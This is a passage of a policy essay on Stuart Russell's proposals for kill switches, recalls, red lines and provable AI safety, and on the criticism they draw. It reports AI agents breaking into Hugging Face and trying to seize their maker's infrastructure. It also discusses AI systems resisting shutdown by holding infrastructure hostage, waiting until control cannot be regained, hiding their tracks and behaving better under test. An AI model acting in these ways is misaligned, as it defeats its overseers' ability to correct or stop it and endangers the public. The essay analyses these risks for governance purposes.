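This objection to a switch is weak when a model runs only on its maker's servers, because the company already decides what those servers run, but it is much stronger once copies have spread elsewhere. In his December 2023 statement to the Senate, Russell proposed that every copy of an open-source system should register itself and contain code that lets a regulator terminate it. In the same statement, he wrote that removing the safety training from open-source models is "trivially easy". Someone who can do that can probably delete the termination code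 too. Russell seems to have recognised the problem, since he told ERR that nobody can stop software from spreading and that the lock has to be in the chips.

A government might also be afraid to use the switch. In a talk reported in Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, Russell imagined AI systems that disable American air traffic control for several weeks and take over the internet when people try to turn them off. Shutting down the internet would collapse supply chains, costing tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps killing millions of people, so the machines would in effect be holding people to ransom. A switch would have to work long before that point, while turning the system off would still do little harm.

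Someone must also have the authority to press the off switch. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers haven't made clear who would press it, what it would shut down and when this would be justified.

Lawmakers have started to answer those questions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, run by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when to act, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary could match the response to the danger, and the Office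 of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says this includes slowing a system down instead of stopping it.

The bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. By September it had stalled, according to the Indian Express. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a state bill that would have required a kill switch. On 18 September 2026 he ordered a panel of experts to study the idea, complaining of the federal government's "abject failure" to oversee AI.

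The EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but this requirement does not apply yet. Such a button lets one user interrupt one system, but it would not stop every copy of a model.

Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that the UK government had rejected calls for a switch. The title comes from a remark about superintelligences "created in the US". A British switch could stop machines in Britain, but the most powerful ones are mostly elsewhere.

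### Involuntary recall

Russell wanted a recall to last until the maker showed that its system would never cross the red line again, and he later proposed a fine as well. Taylor (2023), in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*, reports that Russell told a London technology festival the fine should be 10 per cent of the company's annual revenue. Russell said this would put "the existential risk on the company".

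Other speakers at the festival raised the usual objections to regulation. David van Weel, a NATO official, said rules based on today's AI would be obsolete in two years. Alex Younger, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, feared that too much regulation would leave Britain dependent on China. Roeland Decorte, who runs an AI company, argued that regulators would never have the expertise to know what is inside an algorithm.

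Red lines answer two of these objections fairly well. A rule against breaking into other people's computers doesn't become obsolete when engineers invent a new kind of model. Regulators can also see that a system has broken in without understanding its algorithm. The company has to understand it to get its product back on sale. But regulators would need expertise later, to judge whether the company had fixed the fault.

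The harder problem is that Russell's rule uses the word "never". Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a day and defames a real person in one out of every 10 million, or 100 times a day. Even if it became a thousand times more reliable, it would still defame someone about every ten days. To follow the rule literally, a regulator would have to keep almost every large language model off the market. A regulator who thought this absurd might stop enforcing the rule altogether, even for dangerous offences.

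It would make sense to treat the red lines differently. For defamation, the law could set a maximum rate and make companies pay the victims. For self-replication, where a single failure might be irreversible, the law could reasonably require zero failures. At the hearing, Amodei suggested a milder approach, recalling "or modifying" systems that turned out to be unsafe. Most software companies would prefer modification because they could release a correction within hours. But a quick correction may stop only the failure that someone noticed, and it would give companies much less reason to find out why it happened.

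Russell's proposals became stricter. In July 2023 he asked for recalls after a violation. In his December statement, he wanted developers to provide "proofs" before release that their systems would not cross red lines, including self-replication, breaking into other computers and defamation. No developer of a large language model could have supplied such a proof, so this requirement would have stopped new releases.

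The EU has come closest to involuntary recall. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission decides whether to order a recall, and the company does not have to show that the fault can never recur. The Act's red lines are also mostly bans on things people do with AI, such as social scoring, while Russell wants to ban things the AI itself does. In September 2025 his research centre helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026, but they have not done so.

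In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has occasionally made companies delete algorithms built from data they obtained improperly. No federal law provides for recalling a model because of how it behaves. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither law provides for recalls.

### What the rules would have required in 2026

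Lieu and Moran unveiled their bill days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) connected the two. The Indian Express describes a string of hacking incidents in which agents behaved unexpectedly. Three years earlier, Russell had listed breaking into other computers as a reason to activate a kill switch, so these incidents are a good test of his proposals.

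Under his rule, OpenAI would have had to stop the agents, every copy of them and any program they had left behind as soon as it detected the break-in. But the rule works only if the company detects the break-in. Russell told ERR that agents which steal information have so far been as naive as children robbing a bank, and that it is only a matter of time before they learn to cover their tracks.

The rule also leaves open what counts as a copy. The same model may be running in a test and answering questions for millions of customers. Russell's text covers "any copies", which would mean cutting off those customers too. That may be right if the fault is in the model, but if the fault comes from the instructions given to a few agents, the shutdown would do a lot of damage for little benefit.

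A recall would have applied to any of the models involved that were already on sale. OpenAI could have sold them again only after showing that they would never break into another system. Any unreleased ones could not have gone on sale, because Russell's written testimony makes compliance with the red lines a condition of deployment. Under this rule, OpenAI's customers and investors would have had a direct interest in finding out what went wrong.

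The House bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which took place during a cybersecurity evaluation. The bill gives the government emergency powers only after a "covered incident", and it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that a test is no longer controlled once the agents have reached another company. OpenAI could reply that the bill doesn't require "other structured testing" to be controlled. The draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI's disclosure, so its sponsors did not write it with this case in mind. They could close the gap by exempting a test only if its effects stay inside the test environment.

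The bill also defines loss of control partly as the pursuit of a goal the developer did not intend. This may not cover the King Midas problem. An agent might break into a company to do well on a task it was given. Its goal would be the one its developer intended, and only the method would be unacceptable. Other parts of the definition might cover the break-in, for example if the agent overrode a safety restriction, but Russell's rule is simpler because it applies to the break-in whatever the motive.

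Even where the bill applies, it lacks the incentive that Russell cared about most. It does not specify what a company must prove before switching a system back on. It imposes fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order, but a company that obeyed would pay nothing for the incident. Under Russell's proposal, a company with revenue of $20 billion would owe $2 billion, equal to 100 days of the bill's maximum fine.

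### Aircraft, medicines and reactors

Russell argues more broadly that AI should meet the kind of standard that already applies to aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. He thinks existing safety methods for language models fall far short of that standard. In his written testimony, he said that if the models were nuclear plants, they would "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

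The three industries show safety in different ways. Nuclear engineers calculate how often each pump and valve is likely to fail, and combine these figures into an estimate for the whole plant. Aircraft makers use both calculation and test flights. Drug companies rely mainly on trials, and regulators will approve a medicine, such as lithium for bipolar disorder, even when nobody fully understands how it works. So medicines are a good precedent for making developers show that their products are safe, but not for Russell's view that developers must understand them.

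There is reason to hold AI to a stricter standard than medicines, because a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave better than usual, while a pill has the same effect whether or not it is in a trial. Users also constantly find new uses for chatbots, whereas patients take a medicine roughly as it was taken in the trial.

Russell has tried to quantify the difference in risk between AI and nuclear power. Mint (2026) reports a speech he gave in New Delhi in February, in which he said that European nuclear plants must keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. He contrasted this with the 10 to 20 per cent risk of extinction that some AI companies acknowledge, and with the 60 or 70 per cent that engineers at those companies had mentioned to him. He concluded that "we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million."

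The figure is wrong. A risk of 10 per cent is one million times as large as a risk of one in 10 million, and a risk of 70 per cent is seven million times as large. Even if extinction were certain, the factor would be only 10 million.

He was also comparing a risk per year with a total risk over an unstated period. If the danger were spread evenly over the next ten years, the gap would shrink again:

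| Estimated risk of extinction | Simple ratio to the nuclear limit | Ratio if the risk is spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 million | about 105,000 |
| 20% | 2 million | about 221,000 |
| 60% | 6 million | about 876,000 |
| 70% | 7 million | about 1.1 million |

The conclusion still holds after the correction. Even a 1 per cent risk over a century is about one in 10,000 a year, a thousand times the nuclear limit. The limit for AI ought to be stricter than the nuclear one, because a reactor accident does not kill everyone.

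A better objection is that the nuclear figure comes from an analysis of a design, while the AI figures are personal opinions, and people who have studied the subject disagree widely. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who was on the same panel, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years". Russell's comparison therefore cannot show how dangerous AI is, though it does show that the industry has no calculation of the kind a nuclear regulator would demand.

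### Proof or testing?

Russell prefers proof because testing is a poor way to show that something almost never happens. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 10 million uses, engineers would need about 30 million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use. An attacker looks for the unusual cases that testers missed, as Russell's research group did with Go programs.

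*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Russell co-wrote with Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, sets out how a proof of safety might work. The proof requires a mathematical model of how the AI's actions would affect the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's behaviour stays within those limits. The guarantee can be a probability, such as less than one chance in a million of harm.

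Suppose an AI system controls the valve that fills a water tank 100 cm deep. In the world model, the water rises by at most 5 cm a minute when the valve is open and not at all when it is shut. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. If the system checks the level every minute and always shuts the valve at 95 cm or above, the tank provably cannot overflow, because water below 95 cm cannot reach 100 cm before the next check, and water at or above 95 cm stops rising. This proof holds however the AI decides what to do below 95 cm, as long as something enforces the rule.

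This is attractive for neural networks, since engineers can check what a network does without understanding its billions of parameters. But the proof's guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If a storm makes the water rise by 8 cm a minute, the level can go from 94 to 102 cm between checks, and the tank overflows even though the proof contains no mistake.

Andrew Dickson made this criticism more generally in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that mathematical proofs are about symbols, while the worst dangers from AI are in the physical world, which nobody can model in enough detail. Engineers can prove things about a valve because they built it and know what it can do, but a proof that an AI system will not help anyone make a biological weapon would need a model of which molecules harm the human body.

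Writing the specification is just as difficult. It has to define harm, which is close to giving a machine a complete objective, a task Russell considers hopeless. A specification can be less ambitious because it only has to rule out disasters, not cover everything people value, but somebody still has to think of the disasters. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell says that chimpanzees could not understand how humans might make them extinct, because they cannot comprehend nuclear weapons. If people are in the same position with superintelligence, they cannot list everything the proof should exclude.

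Red lines help here because some are narrow enough for engineers to prove that a system won't cross them. Engineers could plausibly show that a system has no way to send data to computers outside an approved list, which would prevent most break-ins and most attempts by the system to copy itself elsewhere. The proof would cover the network around the AI, so they could treat the AI itself as a black box. Russell's list also includes defamation, which is much harder because a proof would need a record of what is true about every living person. Of the two, only the network restriction looks like a realistic target for proof in the near future.

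A system inside such a barrier would be safer but less useful. Customers want agents that can search the web, send emails and buy things, and each of these abilities needs another hole in the barrier. A proof covering an agent with open internet access would need a model of everything the agent could do there, including what it might persuade people to do.

Russell's written testimony listed several other routes to safety by design. One would confine an AI system to logically sound reasoning, which would prevent false answers, though again only if its starting facts were true. Another would build systems from parts with clear meanings, so that engineers could work out how the whole would behave, as they do with a bridge. Either would probably mean replacing large language models, which companies have shown little sign of wanting to do.

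The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, set aside £59 million for a programme led by Dalrymple to develop mathematical guarantees for AI used in areas such as power grids. Power grids are a sensible place to begin because engineers already have good models of how electricity behaves. Success there would show that proof can make some AI systems safer, but proving that a general-purpose system is safe would still require a model of nearly everything.

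## Do warnings about loss of control distract from present harms or serve the industry?

Many critics of the recalls and kill switches Russell proposes agree that the danger deserves attention but doubt the measures would work. Others think his warnings do damage, either by drawing attention away from people AI is already hurting or by helping the companies he wants to restrain. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, thinks current AI methods are a dead end. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace both the pursuit of AGI and the fear of it to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics.

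### The distraction argument

Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In 2021 she and colleagues including Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell wrote the paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models. The pause letter cited the paper, and on 31 March 2023 she and her colleagues replied in a statement that DAIR (2023) published.

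They complained that the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" ignored harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data to build their products, synthetic media were spreading, and a few people were gaining too much power. They wanted the people affected to have a say in the rules, including workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output and artists whose work companies had taken. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, similarly called fearmongering about existential risks "not constructive".

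The statement accused the letter of addressing none of these harms, which is partly unfair. The signatories had asked for watermarks on synthetic content, as the statement acknowledged, and had complained about unelected technology executives. But the letter didn't address the harms involving workers and data, and neither did Russell's four requests to the Senate.

The DAIR authors also objected to language that attributes minds and aims to machines, because it shifts responsibility away from the people who build them. Russell uses such language, as when he told NDTV in September 2026 that AI systems have "no incentive" to cause a catastrophe that would lead governments to shut down the industry. But his remedies would hold companies responsible by requiring them to withdraw their products, pay fines and accept liability.

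The two sides wanted some of the same laws, and their proposals did not conflict. The DAIR authors thought people should always know when they are encountering synthetic media, and that companies should make their tools safe and be accountable for what those tools produce. Russell asked the Senate for much the same. The DAIR authors also wanted companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models.

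Russell responds to the distraction argument by saying that present and future harms have a common cause. When Science Friday asked him in April 2023 why he had signed the letter, he began with a man who had reportedly killed himself after talking to a chatbot. Russell said engineers could not reliably prevent such behaviour because they did not understand how the models worked, and could only tell a model "bad dog" or "good dog" after each answer. OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 was 29 per cent better than its predecessor at avoiding forbidden answers, but Russell thought it was still far from perfect.

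This is a good answer when the harm comes from a system's unintended behavior, since research that makes a chatbot predictable may also help with more capable systems. But that research doesn't help the workers and artists in DAIR's statement, because a company could understand its model perfectly and still underpay the people who filter its output.

Russell told NDTV that a superintelligent system would avoid causing any catastrophe that people could recover from, because they would respond by shutting it down. It would wait until they could no longer regain control. If he is right, critics would be mistaken to wait for a small disaster as a warning before dealing with a danger they consider hypothetical. But his argument also makes the danger harder to check, because a period without disasters would look the same whether the machines were harmless or waiting. Less capable systems might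 not wait, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did give people a warning.

### Do people worry less about present harms?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the distraction argument into two causal claims. The first is that talk of extinction has some effect, such as increasing hype and investment or making technology executives more prominent. The second is that this effect keeps people from dealing with present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did attract investment, critics would still have to show that investment reduces the effort people put into present harms.

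Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk from AI makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

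Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened.

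The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines on these ratings. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, of which three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance, so they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
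|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
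| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower any rating of immediate harm. In the first study, they raised one of those ratings. Participants in the third study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which just misses the usual threshold after the adjustment. The third study, which was larger and asked each person to rate more outcomes, found a small rise instead. Based on its figures, the true effect probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as in the second study is unlikely.

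Hoes described the result carefully, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study and goes further, concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

### Money and legislators' time

The blog post's conclusion goes too far, because the experiments measured opinions rather than decisions about money or time. A participant can rate two dangers as equally serious, but a foundation with $10 million has to divide it between them, and a senator who worries equally about both has to choose which to raise in a five-minute round of questions. The participants also answered after reading a few headlines, whereas officials and funders hear such warnings for years, often from people who want something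 from them.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the question as still contested. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but notes that the result does not show how the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

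The evidence about legislators is thin but doesn't support the critics. At Russell's Senate hearing, only two of sixteen questions were directly about control. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and told policymakers not to let them distract from more immediate issues, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. These legislators had heard the warnings and still gave priority to more immediate problems.

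Funding is harder to judge because nobody knows where the money would otherwise have gone. Open Philanthropy paid for Russell's research centre because it was worried about advanced AI, and it might never have spent the same millions on the working conditions of content moderators. A better test would be whether funders who support both kinds of work cut one when they expanded the other. The test would also have to cover researchers, because a graduate student who works on control is unavailable to study bias, whoever pays the salary.

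### Hype and regulatory capture

Other critics suspect that the warnings are good for business. A company that says its product could end civilisation is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. The DAIR statement makes a related complaint that such language exaggerates what the systems can do and encourages people to trust their output.

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, said in an October 2023 interview that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", Business Insider reported. He argued that lobbyists could then use this fear to push for strict laws. According to 80 Level, he particularly objected in the same interview to licences for AI, which he said "would crush innovation".

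A licence could protect a large company from smaller competitors. If complying with the rules cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. Volunteers who give their model away could not pay.

At a summit held by the World Economic Forum (2023), Ng said he had not expected to spend so much time persuading governments not to outlaw open-source software. He warned that if the lobbyists succeeded there would be "a lot of losers and a tiny number of winners". Global Venturing reports that he later told corporate investors he thought the companies were lobbying because they had spent billions of dollars training large models and were scared of having to compete with free ones.

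Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat, and that this did not fit what he called Ng's theory of a "big-tech conspiracy". Elon Musk, also quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023), replied that the risk came from supercomputers costing billions, "not some startup in a garage". Musk's reply is more relevant to the law, because a rule that covered only the most expensive systems would spare most of the competitors Ng wanted to protect, though not an open-source model that was expensive to train.

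Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, pointed out that the pause letter's proposed halt at GPT-4 would mainly restrain OpenAI and give other companies time to catch up, including some that employed signatories. Ng had the opposite concern, that rules would protect the leading companies. Both could be right about particular proposals, so asking whom each proposal would burden is more useful than asking whether warnings in general help "the industry".

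Whatever Russell's motives, some of his proposals are open to Ng's objection. Large companies could obtain the licences Russell wanted to require far more easily than a group of volunteers could. The volunteers would also have to make every copy of their open-source model register itself and contain shutdown code.

A large company, however, would have little reason to lobby for his recall rule. It would have taken ChatGPT off the market, and he later proposed adding a fine of 10 per cent of annual revenue. In September 2023 he argued that the industry's influence had worked against regulation. Fortune (2023) reported his complaint that governments had been "lulled into inactivity" by decades of hearing that regulation stifles innovation. He joked that technology companies must have put something in officials' earpieces that repeated the message every night. Companies may well oppose rules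 that would bind them and support rules that would hurt their rivals more, in which case Ng and Russell were each describing part of the same lobbying.

### Altman in 2015 and Turing in 1951

By September 2026 employees of the leading laboratories were issuing the warnings themselves. NDTV asked Russell whether people should believe them, mentioning Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic. Russell said yes, and rejected the "cynical explanation" that they were trying to push up their companies' share prices, because many of them had warned of extinction long before they could profit from it. Altman had raised the danger in 2015, before OpenAI existed. In 1951 Turing had expected machines to take control, and Russell said there were no technology companies then in which Turing could have held shares.

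The answer is effective against one version of the charge, that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products, because the idea is much older than the products. Turing is the better example because nobody suspects him of promoting AI companies, even though companies such as IBM existed in 1951. Altman co-founded OpenAI before the end of 2015, so his warnings and his plans may have been less separate than Russell implied, although OpenAI began as a non-profit.

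Russell's answer doesn't rule out that companies use the warnings now. Altman could sincerely have feared extinction in 2015 and later found that saying so impressed investors and got him meetings with legislators. Ng's accusation is about what lobbyists do with the fear, so it could still be true even if everyone who expressed the fear believed it. The age of the warning doesn't answer the distraction argument either, because a sincere warning can still take up time that officials might have spent on something else.

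Russell asked people to consider what the researchers were saying rather than attribute motives to them. He had been readier to discuss motives in April 2023, when he told Science Friday that money distorts people's thinking. He cited an old saying about people whose living depends on not seeing a point, and thought it partly applied to AI. The two remarks are compatible if a financial interest is a reason to examine a claim more closely but not to dismiss it. That principle also applies to academics. The DAIR authors called academics "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley", while Russell's largest known funder was a grant-maker that already considered the danger important. Such a funder can choose people who already agree with it, so it doesn't need to change anyone's opinion.

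### Are large language models a dead end?

The objection from LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, is about the technology. In 2025 he called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about AGI while building the same kind of system. According to The Decoder, he also argued that large language models were overrated and heading for a technological dead end.

The accusation of dishonesty is hard to apply to Russell because he does not run an AI company. He did help to build the field, and TIME remarks that he spent the first half of his career hastening the arrival of the advanced AI he now warns about.

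Russell partly agrees with LeCun about the technology. He told the Senate that language models were not AGI and that the field still needed several breakthroughs. The Decoder reports that he has also warned of an AI bubble, in which inflated expectations lead to a sudden loss of confidence like the dotcom crash. Both views are compatible with his argument about control, which applies to any machine that pursues the wrong objective and is too capable for people to stop, however it was built. If language models don't lead to AGI, another method may still do so, though people would have more time to make it safe.

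LeCun's objection does more to weaken claims of urgency. If systems like GPT-4 could never escape human control, pausing work on their successors in 2023 would not have prevented that danger and would have needed another justification. Russell did not claim that existing systems posed such a risk, but he told Science Friday that he expected dangerous ones sooner than he had a few years earlier. LeCun could answer that Russell had mistaken fluent text for a sign that they were near.

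Since then, besides breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents have tried to take over the company's own computing infrastructure, as Russell told NDTV. OpenAI regained control, so this was far from the permanent loss that Russell fears, and it doesn't settle whether present methods will lead to AGI. But it shows that a system can act against its makers' wishes, on other people's computers, before it matches people at everything, so present methods could be dangerous even if they never lead to AGI.

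### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more sweeping criticism. They argue that the drive to build AGI comes from a cluster of related beliefs and movements, whose initials they combined into the word TESCREAL. In slightly simplified form, based on Torres's explanation in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* and a critic's definitions of the last two, they are:

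- **Transhumanism**, which holds that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically.
- **Extropianism**, the first organised transhumanist movement, which emerged around the early 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism**, which expects AI to improve itself until it far surpasses people.
- **Cosmism**, which looks forward to colonising space and re-engineering the universe.
- **Rationalism**, a community devoted to thinking more rationally.
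- **Effective altruism**, which uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- **Longtermism**, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

Torres, a former longtermist, told the Truthdig audience that the acronym began as a way to save space. Torres and Gebru were writing a paper on people who had shaped AI, and figures such as Nick Bostrom belonged to so many of these movements that listing them all became unmanageable. In Torres's account, early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by influencing who had children, and some developed transhumanism by asking why they should stop at the best possible humans. Torres says that people who want to accelerate AI and people who fear it will kill everyone both belong to this tradition, because they share a vision of digital minds spreading through space and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to destroy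 humanity first.

The resulting paper appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises its central argument that racism, sexism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. The paper argues that the movement's systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the language of "safety" helps its members evade accountability.

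Ozy Brennan replied in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that the label identifies assumptions that people in Silicon Valley often share without noticing, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all, when an effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

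Gebru has applied the TESCREAL label to Bengio, an academic much like Russell. After Bengio wrote about the danger of rogue AI and cited Bostrom in May 2023, Gebru tweeted that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with TESCREAL, according to People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023). If writing about rogue AI and citing Bostrom is enough, the label could cover almost any academic who takes the danger seriously.

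Russell does have connections to these movements. Open Philanthropy, which Brennan describes as a large effective altruist funder, paid for most of the launch of Russell's research centre. He also advised the Future of Life Institute for years, and the DAIR authors call it longtermist. His 2014 article with Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek included the singularitarian idea of a machine that surpasses people by improving its own design. His picture of AGI giving everyone on Earth a prosperous life also resembles the promised utopia that Gebru and Torres distrust.

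The label fits his main argument much less well. He wants people to keep power over machines forever, which conflicts with hoping that posthumans will replace them. For a future in which machines do most of the work, he recommended better pay for carers and more money for the humanities. His argument does not depend on longtermism either, since a machine that killed everyone would kill the eight billion people alive now. Brennan makes the same point about the wider dispute, which is mostly about facts, arguing that anyone who thinks AI might cause extinction within 30 years has reason to worry without any special theory about future generations.

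According to TIME, Russell had already made his name in academic computer science when he became preoccupied with what would happen if the field succeeded, and his campaigning began with an email from a human rights organisation. The warning he quotes most often is Turing's, from 1951, decades before the extropians organised. The movements' institutions later gave him money and allies, and may have influenced which parts of the problem he emphasised.

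Gebru and Torres could reply that people can absorb an ideology without joining it. Globaia, which has published a guide to their paper, notes that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to these beliefs, and that the paper is about what drives the race to build AGI. On that reading, their theory may help explain why companies and their funders want AGI, but it explains much less about why Russell thinks a machine with a fixed objective would resist being switched off. The validity and limits of the off-switch game don't depend on the ideology of the people who invented it.

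Gebru and Torres's recommendations are closer to Russell's than their theory suggests. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols, instead of attempting AGI. Russell would let companies attempt AGI only after they had shown they could keep control of it, which nobody can do yet. Both positions would stop a company from building AGI for now, though Russell hopes someone will eventually meet his condition.

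## How did his explanation change with the audience and over time?

Russell has been asking about the problem of control since before the Reith Lectures, but he has changed his explanation of why people might lose control and who he says should prevent it. These are matters of framing, which means choosing which aspect of a problem to present, what image to use, and whom to make responsible for fixing it.

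| | Reith Lectures, 2021 | Pause letter, March 2023 | Senate, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Machines pursue objectives that people stated wrongly | Companies race ahead without oversight | Machines' objectives are wrong or, in LLMs, unknown |
| Leading image | King Midas | An out-of-control race | An unanswered email from aliens |
| Harm used as evidence | Social media feeds that make users more extreme | No specific case, only warnings about propaganda and lost jobs | Social media again, and false accusations by ChatGPT |
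| Who must act | AI researchers | Laboratories, or governments if they don't | Congress and a new agency |
| What they must do | Build machines that are unsure what people want | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Recall systems that break the rules |
| How soon | Before general-purpose AI arrives | At once, for at least six months | Rules now, provably safe AI later |

As his explanation changes, Russell shifts responsibility from engineers to companies and then to legislators. The Senate version is coherent. If nobody can find out what a language model's objective is, nobody can correct it, and a law can only refer to what the model does. Red lines on the model's behavior are therefore a natural remedy.

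The letter is weaker evidence of Russell's own thinking, because staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote it. The institute acknowledged that "not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent". The letter also conflicts with his testimony at one point. It ends with the prospect of "a long AI summer", in which people enjoy the systems they already have. Four months later, Russell told the Senate that systems that defame real people "cannot be allowed to remain in the market", and ChatGPT was one of them.

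### The audience or the technology?

ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the lectures and the Senate hearing, so the technology changed along with the audience. Comparing the three occasions therefore can't show whether the audience or the technology changed Russell's explanation.

Other appearances help explain why Russell moved from warning about wrong objectives to warning about unknown ones. In April 2023, he suggested to radio listeners on Science Friday that LLMs might acquire goals of their own. He told senators the same thing three months later, so he was probably responding to the technology rather than to his audience. He also gave a technical reason in his written testimony, which presents the King Midas problem as the most obvious failure within the standard model, then adds that "the situation with LLMs is worse".

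Russell made some of the other changes explicitly to suit his audience. He had given BBC listeners a whole lecture on work, but he told the senators that mass unemployment and the gradual enfeeblement of society were "of crucial importance but not directly related to the regulatory focus of this hearing".

It is harder to tell whether the audience or the passage of time explains Russell's demand for enforceable rules. His examples came from ChatGPT, but he had already called for tighter governance in *Human Compatible* and a weapons treaty in the lectures, and he took the kill switch from guidelines written in 2018. The audience probably explains most of the new emphasis, since senators, unlike radio listeners, can pass laws.

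Better evidence would come from what he told similar audiences before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He testified that he gave extensive analysis to the team that first drafted the EU's AI Act, and that he later advised members of the European Parliament and spoke in committees. If he was already asking European legislators for recalls in 2021, the audience explains the difference between the lectures and the Senate, but if he was telling them about King Midas and assistance games, ChatGPT is the better explanation. His discarded drafts of the Reith Lectures would show the effect of the audience alone, since he rewrote them for listeners while the technology stayed the same.

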